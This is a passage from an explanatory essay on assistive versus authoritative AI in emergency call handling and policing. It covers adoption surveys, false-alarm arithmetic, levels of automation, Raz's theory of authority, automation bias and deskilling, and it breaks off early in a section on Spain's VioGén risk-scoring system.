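# Assistive and authoritative AI in life-or-death public-safety decisions

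## Where AI enters emergency and police work

Emergency call centres, ambulance services and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe and translate calls, detect signs of danger in speech or sound, rank cases by urgency and compare faces with photographs on file. The results can affect whether an ambulance goes out, how fast it goes, and whom the police arrest. Agencies and their suppliers mostly describe these systems as assistance for staff, who still make the decisions. Intrado (2026), an American supplier of 911 technology, states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch help, close an incident or make any real-world decision unless a human explicitly authorizes it. This is a principle stated in a press release about the company's yearly industry report, not a finding about what happens in call centres.

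The emergency number is 911 in the United States and Canada and 112 throughout the European Union. Staffing and job titles vary by country, but the work follows much the same sequence.

### The path of one incident

Suppose a man calls emergency services because he has heard shouting and then a heavy fall in the flat next door. A call-taker establishes the address, asks what he heard and whether anyone is hurt, and types the answers into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. CAD records the place, type, priority and notes for every open incident and lists the crews on duty. A dispatcher reads the record, picks the crews and directs them by radio. In a small centre, one person may do both jobs. Americans call someone in either role a "telecommunicator".

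The call-taker first decides whether there is an emergency. Pew Charitable Trusts' *911 Call Centers Lack Resources to Handle Behavioral Health Crises* (2021) says that call-takers and dispatchers assess the health and safety of everyone involved and decide whether the situation calls for help. The next decisions are the type of incident and its priority, which affect how long the neighbour's call waits behind others, and then which crew to send. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a Californian police chief, writes that a human still answers the call, enters the information, sets the priority and sends an officer, a model that has hardly changed since the 1980s.

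Once they reach the flat, police officers decide whether to go in, whether a crime has taken place and whether to arrest anyone. Paramedics decide on treatment and whether to take a patient to hospital. If a woman there is injured and her partner has left, an officer has to judge how likely he is to hurt her again, perhaps using a risk score, and a detective may have to identify or find him. Prosecutors and judges decide on charges, detention and protective orders.

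Each of these people makes a decision based partly on what someone else has told them. In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, Cottrell and Hsiung recount a finding by the criminologist Hal Pepinsky about patrol officers in the human-run system. When the dispatcher named no offence, or sent the officer to check on a victimless or merely attempted one, the chance that the officer would report an offence was practically zero, even though officers were free to report what they found. This may be partly because calls in which nobody mentions a crime often don't involve one. Still, if the call-taker enters the neighbour's call as a noise complaint rather than a possible assault, the officers will arrive expecting noise, and that initial description may largely determine what they record.

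### Scripts for human call-takers

Even before AI arrived, call-takers worked from protocols, which are written scripts that set what to ask, in what order, and what to do with each answer. A triage protocol sorts cases by urgency and branches like a tree. "He isn't breathing" leads to one set of questions and one priority, and "he's bleeding but awake" leads to another. Call-takers use their own judgement within the script, for example when they choose how to phrase a question or suspect that a caller who claims to be fine is not alone in the room.

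The scripts that emergency call-takers follow can be very dense. Chen and Ma (2026), computer scientists at Vanderbilt University, describe training software that they built with the emergency communications department in Nashville, Tennessee. An AI system plays the callers, and the software checks the trainee's performance against the department's rules. To allow these checks, Chen and Ma translated 1,651 protocol requirements into formal logic. One requires the call-taker to obtain the address within the first three turns of the call. Others set the order of mandatory questions or apply only when the scene has certain features. One trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on, then complained of a system error when the software gave no credit. The software was correct, because the protocol also requires the call-taker to verify the address by confirming the spelling,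 checking the cross-streets or comparing it with the map.

In a test on 1,244 real calls, the software agreed with human experts about compliance in 94.3 to 95.9% of assessments, so a large part of the job is specific enough for a machine to check. Scripts help because a tired person with a screaming caller on the line forgets things. Their drawback is that whoever wrote the script had to foresee the call. When a centre automates part of the questioning, it is often replacing a person who already follows rules but can notice when they do not fit. It is hard to know how often call-takers depart from the script because, as Chen and Ma note, human reviewers check fewer than 10% of calls.

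### Five kinds of output

AI systems now produce outputs at almost every step of this sequence. There are five kinds of output: transcripts or translations, alerts, scores or priorities, identifications, and direct actions. They differ in how much of the decision they leave open.

A tool that transcribes or translates emergency calls leaves most of the decision to the call-taker, who still has to work out what the words mean for the person in trouble. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes tools that transcribe a call as it happens, some of them in several languages at once. A translation requires more trust than a transcript, because a call-taker who does not speak the caller's language cannot check it by ear.

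CISA's examples of alerts include keyword notifications, sent from the live transcript to first responders or a real-time crime centre (a police unit that watches camera and sensor feeds), and gunshot reports from audio detectors. A gunshot alert can open an incident that nobody has phoned in, leaving no caller to question.

Some software does part of the weighing itself and gives the result as a score or a priority. Ramos mentions several unnamed American pilot programmes in which AI handles non-emergency calls, assesses their urgency and routes them. In Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association, a professional body, said that some centres were experimenting with AI triage of 911 calls during major public events such as a big motorway crash. Domestic-violence risk scores, such as the one the officer at the flat might use, are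 another example.

Face recognition, the main police example of AI identification, attaches a name to a person by comparing a camera still with a database of people photographed earlier. Even Police1's *AI in Policing*, a broadly enthusiastic press release on a police trade site, acknowledges that police have wrongly arrested several Americans after misidentifications.

In a direct action, the system acts without waiting for anyone. In Norfolk, Virginia, for example, an AI voice answers the city's non-emergency line, and officials say it handles more than 40% of those calls (WTKR, *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*). The stakes are mostly low, but callers do not always know which line they need, so software in this role also has to recognise emergencies.

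One product may produce several of these outputs in sequence, such as a transcript, a keyword alert based on the transcript, and a higher priority based on the alert. Calling such a product "a transcription tool" would be true but rather misleading, because the label leaves out the alert and the change in priority.

### How far adoption has gone

The latest broad figures date from December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) described research with the same three priorities and attributed it to APCO International, an association of public-safety communications staff, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. The two articles very probably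 describe one survey. If so, the gap between 42% and two-thirds is presumably because "exploring" is a broader term. It is unclear how the organisers recruited respondents, and RapidSOS has products to sell, so neither number is a safe estimate for the whole country.

Respondents would begin by handing over routine work such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. They broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public-safety workers, but that leaves open how much of the work of setting priorities they would let a machine do. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* has more telling figures from a survey of call centres. Asked what would most relieve their workload, 55% of respondents named translation, 49% automated triage, which directly affects who gets help first, and 41% live transcription. Actual use was much lower.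 Among centres that already had AI, 25% used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

Other counts vary widely because they count different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intrado, 2026 | 911 professionals who already use AI | nearly half |
| PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) | public-safety staff of all kinds who use AI in daily work (1,975 respondents) | 23% |
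| EMS1, on the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1 survey | centres that use automated call screening | 4% |
| Fox 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* | Utah's emergency call centres that use AI on non-emergency lines | 24 of 28 |

Police1 reported that the Pulse survey had 1,379 respondents. The survey's 4% and Utah's 24 out of 28 can both be right, since the first is a national figure from 2025 and the second is a later count in a single state. Disclosure is also a problem. According to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public.

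Emergency call centres are adopting AI mostly because they are short of staff. Chen and Ma cite vacancy levels above 25% in many centres and up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction for a new recruit. The Pulse survey found that in 79% of centres the same staff take emergency and non-emergency calls, so when a machine answers a routine call, it frees someone who also answers 911. The centre that serves Salt Lake County receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, and KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports officials' estimate that 70% of them are routine questions, for instance about office hours. According to a paper by NTIA, the US agency that advises the government on telecommunications, AI tools cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at one centre and by 36% on average at another. These figures don't show whether emergency callers get help sooner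 as a result. Norfolk's manager hopes they do but gave WTKR no data to support this.

Rules and training lag behind the tools. In the PowerDMS survey, half of agencies had no AI policy and 66% had given staff no formal AI training, though PowerDMS sells policy and training software and so has an interest in that result. The evidence from police is similar but weaker. Police1's *Why police agencies need an AI adoption strategy, not just AI tools* reports on an April 2026 roundtable, hosted by Microsoft, of a little over a dozen agencies. Of these, 83% had deployed at least one AI tool and 44% had provided no AI training.

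### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Any system that warns of danger can warn when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to warn when something is (a miss). Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that don't. The person who receives an alert also needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the event is.

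Take a detector that monitors 100,000 calls for signs of one particular emergency, which is really present in 100 of them. Let its sensitivity be 95% and its specificity 99%. (The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product.)

| | Emergency present | Emergency absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

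The detector catches 95 of the 100 emergencies. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,900 calls, and 1% of a very large number is 999. The positive predictive value is 95 divided by 1,094, or 8.7%, so more than nine alerts in ten are false. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Improving the detector helps less than one might expect. If its specificity rose to 99.9%, slightly more than half of its alerts would still be false. If instead one call in ten involved the emergency, 91% of the original detector's alerts would be correct. To judge how far to believe an alert, a centre therefore needs to know how often the emergency occurs among its own calls, as well as the supplier's figures for sensitivity and specificity. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide than those two figures,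 because the detector in the table is right on 99.0% of calls, while a device that never raised an alert would be right on 99.9%.

The detector is still useful. After an alert, the chance of an emergency on a given call rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, which is a good reason to ask another question. How much the false alarms matter depends on what people do with them. In August 2025, according to Police1, software searched more than 2,600 drone images of the Italian Alps and flagged a red helmet, which led rescuers to a mountaineer missing for almost a year. A false alarm in that search would have meant only that someone looked at a photograph again. If every alert in the table sent out an ambulance, 999 ambulances would go to calls where the emergency was absent, and some would be unavailable to patients who needed them.

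Someone has to separate the 95 alerts from the other 999 quickly, and Intrado's rule requires that person to be a human. Yet a dispatcher who approved all 1,094 alerts without reading them would still comply, since a human would have explicitly authorized each ambulance. Pepinsky's patrol officers were likewise free to report offences that the dispatcher had not mentioned, but they almost never did. Both cases raise the question of what it means for a person to be the one who decides, and what that takes.

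## What separates advice from authority

Formal authority is decision-making power assigned by law, policy or a job description. A dispatcher who approves every alert unread still has formal authority over the ambulances, but the alerts have de facto authority because the outcome follows them regardless of other evidence. An advisory (or assistive) system produces an output for a person to weigh with other evidence before anything happens. An authoritative system produces an output that a machine acts on directly, or that people act on because their employer expects them to comply. A busy centre can use a product as an authoritative system even if the supplier honestly sold it as advisory.

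### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced ten levels of automation. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and murky water made it hard for operators to steer every movement of a remote arm, so it made sense to give some of the work to a computer. The table follows the later wording in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), with invented examples from ambulance dispatch.

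| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The dispatcher picks a crew from memory |
| 2 | Offers every option | It lists all the crews on duty |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three nearest crews |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It highlights one crew |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the crew when the dispatcher clicks "yes" |
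| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the crew after 20 seconds unless the dispatcher cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the crew and displays a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the crew, and a dispatcher who checks can find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | It sends the crew and displays a notice only in unusual cases |
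| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It sends the crew, and the dispatcher cannot intervene |

The scale mostly covers choosing and acting, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) and allowed each stage its own level. For example, software might transcribe every call and estimate the chance of a cardiac arrest without human help, but leave the dispatcher to choose a crew and send it. A single number for the whole product would not show that the first two stages are highly automated and the last two hardly at all.

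### Why a single scale misleads

Even within one stage, the levels combine several things that can vary separately. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the dispatcher sees, levels 5 to 7 in who sends the ambulance and when, and levels 7 to 9 in what she finds out afterwards. Software that sends a crew at once, tells everyone and lets any dispatcher recall the crew may leave people with more control than software that never sends a crew itself but shows the dispatcher only one of twelve.

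The levels also describe a system's design, which staff may use in unexpected ways. For example, two centres might have the same software. In one, an ambulance leaves only when the dispatcher clicks "yes" (level 5), and she does so within two seconds for nearly every proposal. In the other, the ambulance leaves after 20 seconds unless the dispatcher cancels (level 6), and she reads the transcript and cancels a quarter of the proposals. The first centre has the lower level of automation, but the software determines more of its outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with the researcher Kaber that models of levels and types of automation may not describe how people behave in complex systems. They want research to shift from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

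It is clearer to ask four separate questions: who starts the action, what happens by default if no person acts, who can stop the action, and how much the output changes the outcome. Here are the answers to the first three for the same dispatch software set up in different ways.

| | Approval | Veto | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action | The dispatcher | The software | The software |
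| Default | No ambulance leaves | An ambulance leaves after 20 seconds | An ambulance leaves at once |
| Who can stop it | The dispatcher, by not approving | The dispatcher, within 20 seconds | The dispatcher, after it has left |

The default matters most when dispatchers aren't paying attention. If no dispatcher responded to the illustrative detector's alerts, the approval set-up would leave all 95 detected emergencies without an ambulance, while the veto set-up would send ambulances to those emergencies and to the 999 false alarms. Which default is worse depends on how many ambulances the service can spare.

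To override a system is to reject, stop or reverse what it recommends or does. A dispatcher may receive the system's output while a supervisor has the power to override it. An override can also come too late, as when a dispatched crew is recalled after another patient needed it.

The table omits how much the output changes the outcome because nobody can determine that from a system's design without observing what the staff do.

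### Autonomy, accuracy and "the loop"

People often confuse authority with autonomy, which is roughly how much a system can do without direction. Engineers use "autonomy" to mean both the ability to carry out a broad instruction ("get a crew to the High Street") and the freedom to act without approval. Only the second meaning overlaps with authority. The software that spotted the mountaineer's helmet searched the drone images on its own, but rescuers decided where to go. Staff may have to follow a printed card of triage rules exactly, even though the card has no autonomy.

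Authority is also separate from accuracy. Nobody has to follow a paramedic's hunches, even if they are right nine times in ten, but a dispatcher's order is still an order when it gives the wrong address. A good record can be a reason to give a system authority, but the system has none until someone grants it or staff start treating the system as if it had some.

With a human "in the loop", the process waits for a person to act. With a human "on the loop", it goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. These labels correspond roughly to approval and veto, so they indicate the default and who can stop the action, but not how much the AI's output changes the outcome. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described automated workplaces that gave operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and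 colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. According to the paper, a person can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have enough causal influence to take it.

### Advice adds a reason, a directive replaces reasons

None of this explains what it means to treat an output as an order. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer. It concerns practical authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes from theoretical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, offers a judgement that is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act.

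Suppose a man of 60 rings about chest pain. The dispatcher notices that he sounds calm and that he rang twice last week when nothing was wrong. A colleague says, "I'd send someone." This is advice, and it gives the dispatcher one more reason to weigh against the others. Now suppose instead that the service's medical director has ordered staff to send an ambulance to anyone over 50 with chest pain. On Raz's account, the order replaces the reasons about the caller's tone and last week's calls. The director should already have considered such things when writing the order, so a dispatcher who weighed them again would count them twice.

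Raz calls an order of this kind a pre-emptive reason. It combines a reason to send the ambulance simply because the director ordered it, whatever the order's content, with an "exclusionary" reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The dispatcher can still believe the order is mistaken and tell the director so, but she may not act on that belief.

An order can exclude some reasons for not following it without excluding all of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction excludes an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the order about chest pain might exclude "he sounds calm" but not "the bridge to his street has collapsed".

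This suggests a test for software. Suppose the screen shows a low priority but the dispatcher has good evidence of an emergency. The software's output is advice if her employer expects her to act on the evidence, and a directive if her employer expects her to follow the screen. The same output can therefore be advice in one centre and a directive in another. Strictly speaking, the employer issues the directive, because it has the right to give staff orders, and the software only supplies the content.

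Under Raz's "normal justification thesis", as *The Service Conception* explains it, authority over a person is justified only if she conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her when she intends to follow the authority's commands than when she does not. Raz added that acting on the right reasons must also matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Finding the nearest ambulance easily meets this second condition, but choosing a spouse presumably does not, even if an expert would choose better.

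In an invented example, software is right on 920 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about sending an ambulance, and a dispatcher on her own is right on 850. They disagree on 130 calls, and the software is right on 100 of them. If she always follows the software, she will be right on 920 calls. If she overrides it 40 times and is right on 25 of those calls, the total rises to 930. If she overrides it 60 times and is still right on only 25, the total falls to 910. Overriding the software therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of her overrides are correct. The software's better overall record does not show whether they will be. Counting correct decisions is also not enough to choose between weighing the software's advice and always following it if a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted journey.

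Raz acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* that his account relies on very few ideas and may well seem too thin. Himma raises a major objection in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, which is that knowing better does not entitle anyone to give orders. If a financial adviser would manage your savings better than you do, you may be foolish to ignore her, but you do not wrong her. Stephen Darwall made a related objection and proposed what he calls a second-personal account, on which authority depends on one person's standing to make demands of another and hold them to account. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, set out Darwall's counterexample and the two principles about knowledge behind Raz's reply, without ruling on whether the reply succeeds. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, prefer a simpler starting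 point, on which practical authority is just normative authority over action instead of belief.

*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis also fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. One reason to think so is that people may have a claim to a say in the rules they live under, even if someone else would write better ones. This matters when an ambulance service must decide whether to send its last ambulance to a child with a broken leg or an old man with a fever. Software might apply a policy for such cases more consistently than a tired dispatcher would, but that would not give its supplier the right to set the policy.

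Other critics doubt that orders exclude other reasons. Some say it is unreasonable to set valid reasons aside completely, and others say an order is only a very strong reason to be weighed against the others. The difference matters when the evidence against an order is overwhelming. On the second view, a dispatcher who hears a caller stop breathing has a reason that would outweigh almost any order, whereas on Raz's account we first have to ask whether the order excluded that reason. Both sides can still accept the practical distinction between an output that staff may weigh against other reasons and one that their employer expects them to follow.

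The objections about standing seem to me largely right when applied to software, but they don't undermine Raz's description of how directives work.

### Measuring influence

Formal authority appears in laws and job descriptions, but de facto authority has to be measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "de facto authority" for a state whose commands people generally obey because many of them think it has a right to rule. For software, the belief is unnecessary. A dispatcher may follow a priority code because she trusts it, fears a reprimand or has no time to think. What counts is how far her action changes when the output changes and everything else stays the same:

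influence = P(action | output is "yes", other evidence E) − P(action | output is "no", same evidence E)

Here P means probability. An influence of 0 means the output makes no difference to the action, and 1 means the action always follows the output. A negative value would mean people tend to do the opposite of what the output says.

Suppose two centres replay recorded calls to their dispatchers and randomly set the tool's output to "send an ambulance" or "don't send". The invented results below show how often the dispatchers send an ambulance.

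| Other evidence of an emergency | Share of calls | Centre A: yes / no | Influence at A | Centre B: yes / no | Influence at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 30% / 2% | 0.28 | 96% / 3% | 0.93 |
| Mixed | 30% | 85% / 25% | 0.60 | 97% / 5% | 0.92 |
| Strong | 20% | 99% / 90% | 0.09 | 98% / 10% | 0.88 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.34 | | 0.92 |

At Centre A, the tool's output matters most when the other evidence is mixed. Dispatchers nearly always send an ambulance when that evidence is strong, so they are treating the output as advice. At Centre B, when the output is "no", dispatchers don't send an ambulance in nine cases out of ten, even with strong evidence of an emergency, so the tool has authority in practice. Both centres might have the same written policy that a human decides.

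Ordinary records would overstate the tool's influence because the tool and the dispatcher react to the same evidence. Suppose that in normal use at Centre A, the tool outputs "yes" on 5% of the weak calls, 50% of the mixed ones and 95% of the strong ones. Out of 1,000 calls, 365 get a "yes", and dispatchers send ambulances to about 323 of them (89%). They also send ambulances to 56 of the 635 calls that get a "no" (9%). The difference between these two rates gives an apparent influence of 0.80, more than twice the true average. Dispatchers also agree with the tool on 90% of calls, which could easily be mistaken for blind obedience.

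One weakness of the measure is that it does not show what people would do without the tool. If Centre A's dispatchers would send ambulances to 80% of the mixed calls without it, a "yes" would raise that to 85% and a "no" would cut it to 25%. Nearly all of the tool's influence would then come from stopping dispatchers from sending ambulances. A proper test therefore needs a third group of calls in which dispatchers see no output.

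A high score does not show that anyone is at fault, because it may reflect either sensible reliance or automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. A smoke alarm in an empty warehouse, for example, should have an influence close to 1 because there is no other evidence. Distinguishing sensible reliance from automation bias requires data on accuracy. The score also would not settle a legal question, such as whether an output was the "principal basis" for a decision, because the law has to define how much influence is too much.

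No service could ethically reverse outputs at random on live emergency calls, and dispatchers may be more or less careful when they know a call is a replay.

### Three hard cases

A ranking can leave a call at the bottom of a queue without anyone refusing to help. Suppose one crew becomes free every ten minutes, and in that time the software places one new call above that of an elderly woman who has fallen. She will wait for as long as this continues and dispatchers always take the top call, even though the software sends no crews itself and a dispatcher could pick her call at any moment. If the queue clears by evening and she gets an ambulance, the ranking has no influence on whether she gets one, but its influence on whether she gets one within an hour may be close to 1. The action in the formula therefore needs a time limit. Moving one call up also moves others down, so a test has to count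 the effects on the whole queue.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need or risk into a number and shapes the options people see. Ji mostly discusses life choices such as careers, but the point also applies to the dispatch queue. A ranking is authoritative if managers expect dispatchers to work from the top, and it has de facto authority if dispatchers do so without that expectation. It remains advisory if dispatchers look down the list and move calls when they have reason to.

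A translation can influence a dispatcher's decision, even though it recommends nothing and so looks even less like an exercise of authority. Suppose a Spanish-speaking caller says that her husband is "intoxicado", which often means that he has been poisoned, perhaps by something he ate. The software translates this as "intoxicated", and the dispatcher thinks he is drunk. The dispatcher may then reason carefully from the wrong facts. The influence measure doesn't work here, because it requires us to vary the software's output while keeping the dispatcher's evidence fixed, and the translation is most of that evidence. We can instead keep the caller's words fixed and vary the translation. If dispatchers would send an ambulance in 95% of cases for "poisoned" and 40% for "intoxicated", the choice of word has an influence of 0.55.

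In the encyclopedia's terms, the dispatcher treats the translation as a theoretical authority, a reason to believe the caller said a particular thing. The tool is advisory about what to do but has de facto authority over the facts. Her formal right to override it is of little use because she has no reason to suspect an error. A follow-up question ("has he been drinking?") or a human interpreter could give her a reason.

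When the software shows no alert, the dispatcher has nothing to override. The software may have calculated a 30% chance of cardiac arrest but shown no alert because someone had set the threshold at 40%. Level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale is the closest match because the computer's own rules also determine what the person learns, but at that level the computer has already acted, whereas here it has taken no visible action.

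How much authority a missing alert has depends on how dispatchers interpret it. If they question callers exactly as they did before they had the tool, a missing alert leaves patients no worse off than they would be without it, although a lower alert threshold might have saved some of them. If dispatchers come to assume that the software would have warned them, they will treat a missing alert as a "no" and may stop asking about breathing. Only a comparison with calls handled without the tool can show which is happening.

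Whoever chose the alert threshold has the most control over which alerts never appear, and may have chosen it months earlier in another building. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor a system's behaviour over many cases and change its design. Only systemic oversight can catch a pattern of missing alerts, and only if the software records the scores it did not show.

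## How advice comes to be followed without checking

At the invented Centre B, dispatchers followed the software's "no" nine times in ten, even when they had strong evidence of an emergency. This can happen through drift, the gradual change by which an advisory system gains de facto authority without anyone deciding that it should. Drift has several causes, which call for different remedies. For example, one dispatcher may trust the software too much, while another doubts it but has forty calls waiting.

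### Trusting the output

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on automation bias and describes two kinds of error it produces. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A dispatcher who stops asking about breathing because no alert has appeared risks this kind of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation and overlooks information that contradicts it.

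Training people to use AI does not seem to eliminate automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had at least 20 hours of training in AI, and they could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half of them, chosen at random, were shown its ordinary suggestions, and the other half were shown suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The trial was small, and no group worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better alone.

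In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that told them when to act. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Students in a simulation have less reason to be careful than people whose mistakes can kill, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found that pilots in airline cockpits also relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves.

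### Rare errors

People predictably become somewhat less vigilant about checking advice when experience shows them that it is usually right. Suppose software suggests a priority for every call and makes a serious error on one call in 500. A dispatcher who takes 30 seconds to check each suggestion will spend over four hours on checks for every error she finds. At 50 calls a shift, that is one error every ten shifts, and all her other checks will seem a waste of time. She may also never hear about the errors she misses, because their effects appear later in a hospital or somebody's home.

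A more accurate system can therefore leave more errors uncorrected. In an invented example, the software makes 200 serious errors in 100,000 calls and dispatchers catch 80% of them, so 40 get through. If the supplier halves the errors to 100 but the dispatchers, who now see errors less often, catch only half of them, 50 get through. A centre that tested only the software would record the fall in errors but miss the rise in the number that get through. In practice, the improvement in the software might well outweigh the loss of vigilance.

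### Workload and the cost of disagreeing

Checking also takes time that staff may not have. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on decision aids. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), a study of the Spanish police system discussed below, includes a secondhand report that officers relied more on automated risk scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Eticas had no data on how this affected the women concerned.

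Even a dispatcher with time to check may find it easier to agree. Accepting a suggestion often takes one click, while rejecting it may require a written explanation or a supervisor's approval. Some of this paperwork is justified, since a service would not want a tired employee to dismiss a serious warning with one click, but the extra work falls only on disagreement. If an explanation takes five minutes and other callers are waiting, a dispatcher will probably override only the suggestions she is nearly certain are wrong and accept those she merely doubts. Fear of being blamed for an override that goes wrong also discourages her from rejecting suggestions.

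Disagreeing with a score is even harder when it determines who gets help. A police officer who raises a woman's risk level may be committing colleagues to patrols they have no time for. Even an officer who is sure she is in danger may hesitate, because the patrols would have to be taken from another case.

### Losing the skill to check

Someone who has time to check and no reason to fear disagreeing still needs to know how to do the job without the tool. The main recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after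 they introduced such software at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

The drop is worrying because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same months. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. Either lost skill or reduced attention would matter to an emergency call centre, which has to keep answering calls when its software is down.

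A different problem is that new staff may never learn to assess calls without the software. A call-taker who learned the work before it arrived remembers how to question a frightened caller without prompts, but a newer colleague may have seen the software's priority on every call since the first day of training.

### Too many false alarms

People can also err in the opposite direction and ignore a system that is often right. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the tendency to disregard a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". In some of the experiments they cite, people knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over the result.

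False alarms can lead people to ignore real emergencies. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If dispatchers did this with the illustrative detector described earlier, whose alerts were correct 8.7% of the time, they would respond to about 95 of its 1,094 alerts. Without other evidence to help them choose, they would respond to only about 8 of the 95 real emergencies the detector had found and ignore the other 87.

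A centre can have both failures with the same product. Dispatchers who have learned to dismiss its alerts may still assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears.

De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do, which are bound to be wrong some of the time. This pattern suggests that police officers would be sceptical of software that predicts whether a man will attack his partner again, and officers in Spain were sceptical at first.

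### VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a police system that scores the risk of repeat domestic violence, in July 2007. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 it had handled the cases of more than 831,500 women and over 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the ministry's current rules for the system, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). Officials told the New York Times, in an investigation reprinted by The Star, that police were sceptical of the algorithm at first but that it soon became part of everyday work.

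When a woman reports violence, an officer completes a form with 35 indicators, which are listed in the ministry's manual for officers, *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020). They cover the history of violence, the man's behaviour and record, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances. For example, officers record whether the man has used a weapon, whether his attacks or threats have escalated in the past six months, whether he has attempted or considered suicide, and whether the woman thinks he could kill her. Officers must answer from all the evidence they can gather, including witnesses and documents, and may never give the form to the woman to fill in.

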